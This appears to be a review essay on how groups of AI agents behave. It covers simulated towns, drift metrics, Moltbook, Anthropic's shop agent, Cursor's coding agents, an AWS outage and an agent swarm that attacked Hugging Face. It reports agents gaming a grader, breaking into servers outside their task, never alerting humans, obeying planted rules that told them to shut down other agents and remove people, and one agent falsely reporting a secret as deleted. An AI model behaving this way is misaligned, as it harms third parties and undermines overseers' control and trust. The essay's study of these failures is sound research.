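The increase for Claude comes from a single quarrel. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and had burned the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and stole credits from it twice. Kade's conduct did depend on its neighbours, because without the arson it would have had nothing to avenge. But Kade attacked nobody else, so there is little sign that its norms had changed. The increase could also be random variation. Kade broke the rules three times in 4,122 actions, and at that rate it would have had about a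 one in four chance of breaking none in its 1,826 actions in the Claude town.

The drop for Grok is much larger. At the Grok town's rate, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 violations instead of ten. This difference is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because one punch led to another in the Grok town, which makes the whole feud closer to a single event than to many independent ones. The jobs also differed. The Grok town's rate covers all ten jobs, including the conflict mediator, a job that a Gemini agent held in the mixed town.

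Akkil and colleagues reply that the model matters more than the job. The risk researcher broke a rule in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the Grok town. But both the model and the neighbours differed between these two cases. A fairer test would compare the same three Grok characters across the two towns, which the released logs should allow.

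The explanation for the drop is also unsettled. Akkil and colleagues credit the influence of a "low-violation majority" in one place but describe the mixed town as having a "high-violation majority" in another. The first description is right by head count, because two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations. The third Gemini agent broke a rule in only 0.6% of its actions, compared with 7.8% for Flora. Agents on the same model differ so much that the fall in Gemini's rate from 5.3% to 4.2% means little. Akkil and colleagues also suggest that violations in the mixed town might have plateaued because agents grew more restrained, but the offenders may simply have died.

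All these figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up "several times" and report that the broad pattern held, but they don't say how many runs they did or how much the results varied. If "several" means three and the Grok town collapsed every time, the true chance of collapse could be as low as 37%. Their limitations section fairly describes the findings as illustrations rather than causal claims about the models.

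### A monitor that flagged honest reports

Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions and flag lies, then checked the flags against the ledger and other records. Of the 28 flags in the mixed town, 12 were correct, seven were wrong and nine could not be checked. The model sometimes flagged agents that had told the truth about another agent. In the Gemini town, an agent complained that a peer had stolen five credits and committed arson. The model flagged the complaint as a fabrication, but the records confirmed both the theft and the arson.

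A group that used such a classifier to discipline its members would punish the agents that report faults. The audit that followed may contain a similar mistake. It counted a statement about Lux as misinformation, but an agent that trusted the town hall's record could have made it in good faith.

### An index of drift

Operators want to notice drift before it does damage. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) divides drift into three kinds. In semantic drift, an agent's output moves away from the original intent, as when an agent writing financial reports gradually stresses opportunities more than risks. In coordination drift, the agents work together less well, for example because the agent that distributes tasks starts to favour some agents over others. In behavioural drift, an agent develops new habits, such as storing notes in the chat history instead of the memory tool.

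Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines twelve measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change from the agent's first 20 interactions. The measures fall into four groups of three: response consistency (30% of the weight), tool use (25%), coordination (25%) and behavioural limits, such as how often humans have to step in (20%). A score below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions triggers an alarm.

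The index can miss severe failures because of how it weights its measures. If all three coordination measures fell to zero and nothing else changed, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not low enough to trigger an alarm. The index also measures change rather than quality. The warehouse's checking agent would keep a high score while reading the old folder every night, because it would use the same tools and send the same kind of report. An agent that learned from its mistakes would lose points because its behavior would change.

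Rath reports that drift cuts the rate of successful tasks from 87.3% to 50.6%, and that three countermeasures together remove 81.5% of the drift. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows with synthetic labels for right and wrong answers, not from running agents, so they reflect the assumptions in the simulation. The paper's title and abstract are ambiguous about this, and its limitations section describes the data as coming from "enterprise applications in financial services". The paper's index may still be a useful starting point, but it gives no evidence of how fast real agents drift, and observations of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, conflict with the simulated results.

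### Memory and the rules agents make

Real agents do change their behavior over repeated interactions if they can remember them. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) had five coding agents share one computer. Each agent had to rebuild a program from the finished version and its manual. This required running the finished version, but only one agent could use the computer at a time. The agents bid credits for time, exchanged private messages, and voted on the order. They worked through up to four tasks, each with a 25-minute deadline in the basic set-up. Unlike Anthropic's agents with incompatible instructions, they could all succeed, although they had to compete for time.

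The agents' prompt made bids the main criterion, but agents running on the newer models added their own rules. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number, and another later cited this as the established rule. Two agents agreed to alternate for the rest of a task. Some gave up a better slot to keep an earlier promise. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 referred to reputation in 30% of negotiation rounds, and those on GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27%. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 did neither.

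These relationships disappeared when the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. With GLM-5.3, returned favours fell from 18% of rounds to zero, and coalitions from 27% to zero. An operator who clears agents' memories to stop drift may therefore also erase the agreements by which they share resources.

It is unclear whether that would be a loss. In 6% of rounds with GLM-5.2, some coalitions shut out agents whose requests resembled a favoured partner's. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the agents' rules improved their work overall, and did not compare the rules with a central scheduler. In some runs, bidding wars later replaced the agreements, perhaps partly because the agents' reports after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that had failed. The percentages also depend on AI judges, which looked for categories that another AI model had first drafted from the same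 kind of conversations. A reputation for keeping promises also does not help a group find out whether a peer's work is correct.

Memory can also change an agent more broadly. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, swapped either the personality prompts or the accumulated memories of two agents that ran on the same model. Either swap moved the recipient's scores on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way towards the donor's. When the team swapped two agents' memories and conversations and restarted their simulated world, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn. All twenty test pairs used the same donor, which had a strongly authoritarian personality, so ordinary memories might have less effect. Still, a safety test at the start of a long run takes place before the agent has the memories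 that will later shape how it behaves.

### What repetition shows about chance

Alisch and colleagues also ran the same world ten times, for about 700 hours in total. It had 50 agents with different personalities and no tasks, which could communicate through a public feed, private messages and group chats. In every run, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs, which the researchers defined as being in contact for at least seven hours in a row.

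Of 37 statistics about the whole world, 32 were stable across the ten runs. Individual friendships were much less predictable, although some recurred more often than chance would explain. The number of pairs that became friends in at least four runs was 1.9 times the number expected from each agent's sociability. The researchers could not detect this effect with only five runs.

This suggests that a single run can be a fair guide to general patterns, such as how quickly contacts decline, but a poor guide to particular events, such as Kade's revenge. However, Alisch and colleagues' world had no scarcity and no deaths. In Emergence World, an early death permanently changes the group, so small accidents could have larger consequences. Changing the model or the set of personalities also altered the networks considerably, and Alisch and colleagues found recurring friendships only in their original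 configuration. The researchers work mainly at the company Prior Computers, which has not released its platform, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the runs.

Repeating a simulation takes less compute if the model does not have to act in every round. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to describe a strategy for a game and then write it as a program. The prompts asked for either selfish strategies or ones that served the group. The programs played 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256, and the researchers tested each mix of strategies 200 times. The players were fixed programs, not agents in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. They had no memory between games and could not talk.

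All three games reward individuals for behaviour that harms the group. In one, each player can keep one unit or put it into a common fund that doubles it and shares it equally among the players. A contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64, so the incentive to keep the unit is much greater in the larger group.

Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copy the strategies of more successful peers, and repeated the simulation 100 times for each game and group size. The scores below range from 0% for the worst possible total result to 100% for the best.

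| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster if enough players contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, selfish strategies took over in all three games. Small groups did better partly because some of them happened to contain only cooperative players, and their success attracted imitators. If half the population is cooperative, about 6% of groups of four contain only cooperative players, and practically no groups of 64 do.

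Group size affected the results even without imitation. In the harvesting game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four with every mix, but even an all-cooperative group of 64 reached only about half of the best possible result. Running a ten-agent test a hundred times would therefore not show how a group of hundreds behaves.

### Could the first days have predicted the outcome?

Akkil and colleagues say that the towns diverged visibly within the first week and that predicting their fate from early data looks "tractable". This is less impressive because the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns had already fallen silent by about then. A simple test would be to try predicting each town's fate from the classifier's early daily counts.

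| Town | Violations flagged by day 2 | By day 7 | Alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 144 | 414 | 0 |
| Gemini | 29 | 249 | 10 |
| Mixed | 23 | 127 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An alarm based on violations would have caught the Grok town in time. But it would also have flagged the Gemini town, where nobody died, and missed the GPT-5-mini town, which died out with few violations. In the mixed town, the classifier recorded 162 new violations on day 11, the most of any day and more than a quarter of the total for the whole run.

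If the agents died because they could not pay for energy, their credits would have been a better warning sign. An operator could check each day whether agents earn as much as they spend. Akkil and colleagues measure the economy only at the end of the run and only in towns with survivors, so their economic indicator is missing for the two towns that died out.

Searching the existing data for a better indicator would prove little, because five towns are too few to choose among indicators. Two towns kept all their agents and three did not. An indicator with no connection to survival would still put those two at the top or bottom of the ranking 20% of the time. With eleven such indicators, the number Akkil and colleagues use, the chance that at least one does so is about 91% if they are independent of one another. Their indicators are not fully independent, so this figure is approximate.

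The outcome to predict also needs a clear definition. Akkil and colleagues define collapse as the loss of more than half the agents before the end of the run. Three of their towns meet that definition, but they apply the label only to the Grok town. They put the GPT-5-mini town in a category that requires an intact population.

They have not tested any warning rule on new runs. For a proper test, researchers would choose an indicator and a threshold in advance, use them to predict the fate of new towns after, say, three days, and then let the towns keep running. They would also need set-ups whose outcome they don't already know. If every run with the same model ends the same way, as Akkil and colleagues suggest, researchers could predict the result from the model's name as well as from any early data.

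Alisch and colleagues came closer to such a test, although for friendships rather than collapse. They measured the emotions and traits that two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact. Pairs whose expression was both similar and unusually strong became lasting pairs at 1.24 to 1.30 times the average rate. This signal also predicted which pairs would last in data held back from the analysis, and did so better than the agents' personalities or general activity. But it didn't improve on predictions based on how much the two agents talked once they were in contact. It also failed to carry over to ten worlds that ran on another model, Llama 4 Scout, so operators may need to retest a warning sign whenever they change the model.

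## Observations of agents in real use

The agents in the simulated towns could not harm anyone outside them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents working mailboxes, chat accounts and virtual machines, and invited twenty AI researchers to test the agents for two weeks.

### Six agents on two chat servers

Each agent ran around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, files and messaging services. Each had a human owner, a long-term memory file and a daily log, and could rewrite these files and its own instructions. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat service Discord. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a different Discord server. Neither group mixed models, unlike the fifth town in Emergence World.

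The agents did less on their own than this set-up allowed. Humans started most of their actions, and the agents rarely scheduled work for themselves, even when told to act independently.

OpenClaw has a heartbeat that prompts the agent to go through a checklist every 30 minutes by default. If the agent finds nothing that needs attention, the software hides its reply. During the study, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the owner saw nothing then either, so the owner could not tell whether there had been a heartbeat. In a gray failure, by contrast, the heartbeat still arrives on time despite the fault. People found the stalled jobs themselves, then restarted them or told the agent to check its email.

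### Nine days of replies

In one test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During it, the two agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a job that would check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

This was a coordination failure. Each agent followed its instruction, which had no stopping condition. The cost was small, about that of eight unprotected runs in the experiments with planted false claims.

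Programs that agents leave running may matter more. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop, but it left the first two running.

In another test, Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. Ash recognised the mistake, even though it ran on the same model, but did not intervene. Flux sorted out the confusion on its own after about six minutes. Nobody had made Ash responsible for correcting Flux, but a single case can't show whether that was why it didn't intervene.

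### Bad rules and useful warnings

Ash also kept in its memory a link to rules for running the chat server, stored in an online document that someone other than its owner could edit. When harmful rules appeared there, Ash obeyed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also sent Jarvis the link and explained the rules without being asked.

Shapira and colleagues regard this as extending the outsider's control to a second agent. They describe no harmful act by Jarvis, so the case is evidence of exposure rather than of a completed cascade. If Jarvis had adopted the rules, one edit to the document would have misled both agents at once. The link would then have given them a common cause of failure, rather than a fault that spreads from one agent to the other.

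Agents shared useful knowledge the same way. Doug taught Mira to download research papers, but assumed that Mira's machine was set up like its own. Mira had no browser, and its first download was suspiciously small. It opened the file, found a test that the website uses to block robots, and asked Doug for help. Doug suggested another address, which worked. An agent can notice a bad download instruction because the download fails, but it can follow a harmful rule without getting any error.

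The same pair provided the study's clearest example of mutual monitoring. A researcher separately asked each agent to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded both to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent activity to a shared channel. Doug recognised the request in Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was probing their file systems. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests from the researcher and asked their owner which of them had judged the risk correctly.

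This warning depended on evidence from outside Mira's own record: the researcher had made the same request twice. It did not require a checker running on a different model, since Doug and Mira ran on the same one. The shared channel brought the two accounts together. But the warning came after Mira had moved the file, and it might not have come without the owner's reminder.

In a further test, an email told both agents that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account. Both correctly judged the email to be a fraud, and one called their agreement "good redundancy". But both had checked the claim by sending a question to that same chat account, and an impostor using it would also have told them that nothing was wrong. Their verdicts relied on a single source, as did those of the three agents that had read the same entry in the stock table.

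Peers can also raise the wrong alarm. Ash had promised to keep a researcher's secret, and she later asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash lacked a tool for deleting emails, so it reset its own mail program and reported that the secret was gone. The next day, it described the episode on Moltbook, the social network for agents. An agent from outside the study, apparently relying only on Ash's post, then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Ash had stolen nothing, but its claim that the secret was gone was false. Ash's owner discovered this by looking in the online mailbox, where the email remained.

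### Drift on Moltbook

Moltbook offers a much larger sample than six agents. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined about 290,000 posts by 38,830 accounts, from the site's launch in late January 2026 to 8 February. They studied whether agents change as they take part in an agent society, and whether they grow more alike.

They converted each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For every agent with at least ten posts, the team averaged the vectors of the first half of its posts and those of the second half. The agent's drift was then

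D = 1 − cosine(early average, late average).

Two further measures tested for a collective trend. One compared the direction of each agent's shift with the average shift of all agents. The other compared how close an agent's earlier and later posts were to the centre of all posts on the site.

Drift was modest, and smaller in agents that posted more. Individual agents' shifts barely resembled the average shift, and agents were as likely to move away from the centre as towards it. The average content of the site settled within days, but individual posts stayed varied.

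Some of the measured drift is noise, because the average of a few posts varies by chance. If two posts by an unchanging agent have an average similarity of c, and each half contains n posts, the expected cosine is roughly

c / (c + (1 − c)/n).

With c = 0.4, an unchanged agent would show a drift of 0.23 after ten posts and 0.03 after a hundred. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples may explain the larger shifts of less active agents. The busiest agents may therefore appear stable partly because their drift is measured over more posts.

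The team also ran two other tests that measured influence directly. In the first, they took ten posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten were closer to the ones with the most upvotes and further from the ones with the fewest. The shift was no greater than when the team shuffled the scores at random. In the second, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were.

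Li and colleagues conclude that an agent's posts mostly follow from its model and its initial instructions. This is plausible because reading a post does not change the model, and OpenClaw puts the agent's personality file back into its context on every turn. A post can have a lasting effect only if something from it enters the agent's stored files. Contact on Moltbook was also shallow. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.9% of interacting pairs commented on each other's posts. Agents that share a codebase and message one another all day have far more chances to change one another.

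### Why another study found drift

Feng and colleagues followed Moltbook for a month and did find drift. They used the same software to measure how closely the meaning of an agent's posts and comments matched its profile description. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 over the first seven days. The median for a post paired with a random agent's description was 0.491, so by then the descriptions were little guide to what the agents wrote.

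The two results can both be right. An agent that introduces itself on its first day and then writes about other subjects will move away from its description. If it keeps writing about those other subjects, the first and second halves of its posts can still look much alike. An operator who wants to detect drift therefore has to decide whether to compare an agent with its instructions or with its own past. In the warehouse, a stock agent that stopped counting aisles in its first week would look stable from the second week on if the operator compared it only with its own recent behavior.

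Feng and colleagues also report that agents posted more after their most popular post, and that the posts that followed matched the agents' descriptions less. Neither finding shows that upvotes caused the change. If popular posts tend to come early, most of an agent's posts will come after its most popular one anyway, and the match with descriptions was weakening over time regardless. The test with shuffled scores is better evidence about whether upvotes caused the change.

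The lack of a common direction may not have lasted either. On 9 February, the day after Li and colleagues' data end, accounts published 356,389 posts containing commands for a new digital token, 96% of that day's total. Li and colleagues might well have found a common direction if they had included these posts, although they removed any post repeated identically more than 1,000 times. Individually stable agents can still act in unison when many of them share an incentive.

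Other agents noticed the flood, and Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about it in communities devoted to other subjects. Of these, 305 were complaints. Half of the unaffected communities that discussed the flood had at least one complaint. But about 597,000 token posts appeared over the month, nearly 2,000 for every complaint, and the number of complaints does not show whether any account stopped posting because of them.

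### A shop agent and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent that had authority over another, unlike the agents on Moltbook. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and later in New York and London too. It bought stock, set prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees looking for bargains. According to Anthropic, it also kept balances and cash-flow projections in notes.

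In its first months, Claudius worked alone and lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. The two agents discussed the business in their own chat channel.

After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. The manager also refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Over the same period, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspects that the business may have begun to make money despite its manager.

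The approval rate alone does not show how poor the supervision was, because many of the requests may have been reasonable. Anthropic could have measured the quality of supervision by planting requests that a good manager should refuse, as the warehouse manager did with false orders.

Some of the manager's failures are clear without such a test. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights the manager, which was supposed to keep Claudius on task, talked with it for hours about "eternal transcendence".

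Anthropic's explanation is that the manager and the shopkeeper, Claudius, ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. It also suspects that many of the problems came from training the model to be helpful, which made the agents treat customers like friends. The manager had the same training as Claudius. Doug and Mira also ran on the same model as each other, but Doug had received the suspicious request himself and had already refused it, whereas the manager mostly heard about the shop from Claudius.

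Procedures helped more. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. The stock system also started showing what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. These changes gave Claudius facts when it made a decision, rather than a second opinion. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, also did well, and Anthropic credits the clear division of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. More forceful instructions eventually ended the late-night conversations.

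### Coding agents that waited for one another

Dividing roles also helped Cursor, the code-editor company whose agents worked on one codebase for weeks. At first, all the agents had equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Only the agent holding a lock was supposed to change the file, which kept two agents from claiming the same task.

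Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some failed while holding it. Others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, Cursor found that twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because most were waiting.

If an agent must hold a shared lock for a fraction f of the time each task takes, the group can work at most 1/f times as fast as a single agent. At f = 40%, the limit is 2.5 times, regardless of the group's size.

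An abandoned lock is also a failure detection problem, because the waiting agents cannot tell whether its holder is dead or still busy. The usual remedy is to make locks expire after a set time, but then a slow agent can lose its lock in the middle of a change.

Cursor instead let agents read the file freely and rejected a change if the file had been altered since the agent last read it. This removed the waiting. But with no agent in charge, the agents chose small, safe tasks and avoided difficult ones, so the group stayed busy for long periods without making progress. A monitor that counted finished tasks might have missed this stall.

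The arrangement that worked better had planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without coordinating with the rest. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the work should continue, and the next cycle began afresh. These cycles also limited how long a stalled agent could do harm. The judge looked at results rather than at whether agents were still active, and the fresh start removed an agent that had drifted off task even if nobody had diagnosed the problem. Some stalls were still not caught in time, since Cursor reported agents that ran for far too long.

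Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent responsible for quality control and for resolving conflicts between changes, but dropped the role because it became a bottleneck and the workers could already resolve most conflicts themselves. Cursor tried these arrangements one after another on its own product, so its account is better evidence of how each one failed than of how much the last one improved the work.

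### What gets published, and who steps in

Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and did not record every attempt that found none. They describe eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents mostly held up, but these counts can't be used to calculate a failure rate because of how the cases were collected. Anthropic and Cursor sell the technology they describe. Anthropic was frank about the shop's mistakes, but its account may favor memorable incidents, such as the onion contract, over routine ones, such as a month of slightly wrong prices.

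People also change the outcome by intervening. Before the nine-day test, an owner saw two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, panicked and took Flux down. A user had in fact been prompting them every few messages. At the shop, Claudius once announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, and the staff had to reverse it. Such interventions cut cascades short, so nobody learns how far they would have spread or whether the agents would have recovered. The records of a group that people rescue every week can therefore look much like those of a group that rarely fails.

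On Moltbook, it is often unclear whether an agent or its owner initiated a post. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell them apart by timing. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, so regular posting suggests an agent acting alone, while irregular posting suggests a human prompting it. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear.

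The share of agents classed as autonomous is probably too low. An agent may wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts with independent probability p each time it wakes, its score is √(1 − p). An agent that skips more than a quarter of its turns therefore scores above 0.5 and is not classed as autonomous, even if no human was involved. But skipped turns alone cannot raise the score above 1, so the larger group, which scored above 1, needs another explanation, such as human prompting or technical faults. Ning Li also cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed at the time. The drift studies may therefore have measured owners' habits as well as agents'.

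The shop also had no comparison group. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conversable Complexity* that a good testbed for groups of agents needs runs that researchers can compare and results that hold up when incidental details change. The shop met neither requirement. While the manager was at work, Anthropic also upgraded the model, added tools, rewrote instructions and opened new locations, and its employees grew tired of haggling.

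Anthropic could have separated the manager's effect from these changes by switching the manager on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Long-lived agents would still complicate the comparison. Claudius might keep following the manager's rules from its notes while the manager was off, and the discounts it granted in those weeks would still be in the accounts when the manager returned.

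## Incident reports from an automated cloud and an agent swarm

The owners of the chat agents and the staff around Claudius could usually see trouble and step in. Two incident reports describe failures that got past the people in charge, in enough detail to follow step by step. The first covers an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025, which involved conventional automation and no AI agents. The second covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing.

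### Two processes and an empty address record

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* covers a failure in Northern Virginia that lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October until 2:20 p.m. the next day. The failure started with DynamoDB, a database that AWS sells and also uses in many of its own services. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in a directory of network addresses. The machines behind the name change constantly, so AWS software keeps the directory up to date.

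One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the latest list. The copies run independently in separate locations so that if one fails, the others can carry on. Before an Enactor starts applying a list, it checks once that the list is newer than the last one applied.

That night, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. While it worked, the Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor applied one of them and began deleting lists that were many versions old. Around the same time, the slow Enactor, relying on an outdated check, overwrote the new list with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted the old list, even though it was now in use. This emptied DynamoDB's address record and prevented any Enactor from applying another list, so engineers had to make repairs by hand.

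This was a coordination failure, since each Enactor worked as designed and the fault lay in how their actions combined. Redundancy made the failure possible, because a single Enactor would have had no other Enactor to overtake it. A check at write time, like the one Cursor adopted for its shared task file, would have rejected the old list.

The empty record was a common cause of failure for the services that relied on DynamoDB. They all lost the ability to open new connections at the same time. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes, and connections worked again by 2:40 a.m. The database failure therefore made up only a fifth of the outage's length, and a cascade made up most of the rest.

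### A recovery that caused new failures

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and renews it through a check every few minutes. The check needed DynamoDB, so the leases began to run out when it lost access to that database. EC2 then stopped starting new machines on those servers and reported too little capacity, even though the servers were healthy and the machines already on them kept running. The check was in effect a failure detector that wrongly suspected working servers.

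When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew so many leases that the attempts expired before they could finish and then rejoined the queue. This was a metastable failure, so repairing the database didn't end it. AWS had no procedure for this. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the lease managers, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

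The backlog then moved to the software that gives new machines their network settings. New machines started but could not communicate, so they failed the health checks of the load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. As the checks alternated between failing and passing, working machines kept dropping out of service and coming back. This overloaded the health-check system, and its delays triggered an automatic switch that removed more capacity.

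AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers stopped the health checks from triggering automatic failover, and the healthy machines returned to service. AWS also plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

| Step | Began | Kind of failure | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Enactor restores an old list and another deletes it | 11:48 p.m. | Coordination failure | Repair by hand, complete at 2:25 a.m. |
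| Services lose their connection to DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. | Common cause | The same repair |
| Leases run out on healthy servers | After 11:48 p.m. | Cascade, through a monitoring error | Renewal of all leases by 5:28 a.m. |
| Lease renewals overload the lease managers | 2:25 a.m. | Cascade that sustains itself | Less incoming work and restarts |
| Network settings reach new machines late | 5:28 a.m. | Cascade | Less load, normal by 10:36 a.m. |
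| Health checks remove working machines | 5:30 a.m. | Cascade, through a monitoring error | Automatic switch turned off at 9:36 a.m. |

A smaller failure shows why planning only for crashes is not enough. The customer support website moved to another region, as designed. It could bypass the account-checking system if that system did not respond, but the system responded with invalid data, so the website locked out legitimate customers.

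AWS wrote the summary itself and did not report how many customers were affected or how many requests failed. The summary is most useful for establishing the order of events.

### Agents that should have worked alone

Two reports on the Hugging Face attack appeared on 26 August 2026, one of them from OpenAI. For the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment. However, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, so what is known about those safeguards comes from OpenAI.

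The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. Many of its 898 tasks may be impossible, and 198 have not been solved by any model. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents began to use it as a message board.

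About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the aim spread

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an apparently impossible task asked for help on what became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted there. At first many worked on genuine solutions, but by 10 July most messages were about making a forbidden solution look legitimate to the test's grader.

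The agents had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an AI grader would read their transcripts. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, so much of this work was based on a false belief. Hundreds of agents shared this belief because they relied on the same paper.

The attack grew out of this work because agents hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July one agent found leaked passwords and posted them, and early the next morning it found a way to read files on one of the company's servers. After another agent confirmed the discovery, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. The agents eventually ran commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

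Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify why 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour had done so. According to the classification, 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. OpenAI describes the search for solutions as the main motive, whereas Wijk and colleagues put the grader first. Since most agents expressed both motives and the team did not check the classification closely, the evidence does not establish which was the main one. Most of the agents in this incident already had the aim and needed only a way to pursue it, whereas agents in the experiments on spreading ideas took up a cause that was new to them.

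### How roles formed

The roles were unplanned. About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer became a coordinator that sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents became recruiters that looked for peers whose budgets had nearly run out and pressed them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks.

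The agents also developed rules to prevent coordination failures, including holds, vetoes and a single owner for some shared files. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file, then announced a countdown and uploaded a copy when nobody objected. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and stopped writing to the file so that the two didn't overwrite each other. In another case, an agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier step. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing their messages, but Wijk and colleagues found an agent that trusted a signature without checking it.

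The agents also watched for failed peers. When a volunteer went silent after a dangerous experiment, others concluded within about ten minutes that it was permanently gone and warned everyone not to repeat the attempt. Some of this mutual monitoring of state and work was competent, but it served the group's aim and not OpenAI's.

### Dissent without an alarm

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but carried on in other ways. A peer's objection could change an agent's plans, at least when the agent had asked for feedback. A third agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and put the idea to the board, then dropped it after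 a peer vetoed it as manipulation of a real person.

No agent alerted a human. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task, some saw no way to reach a person, and some raised the problem on the board instead.

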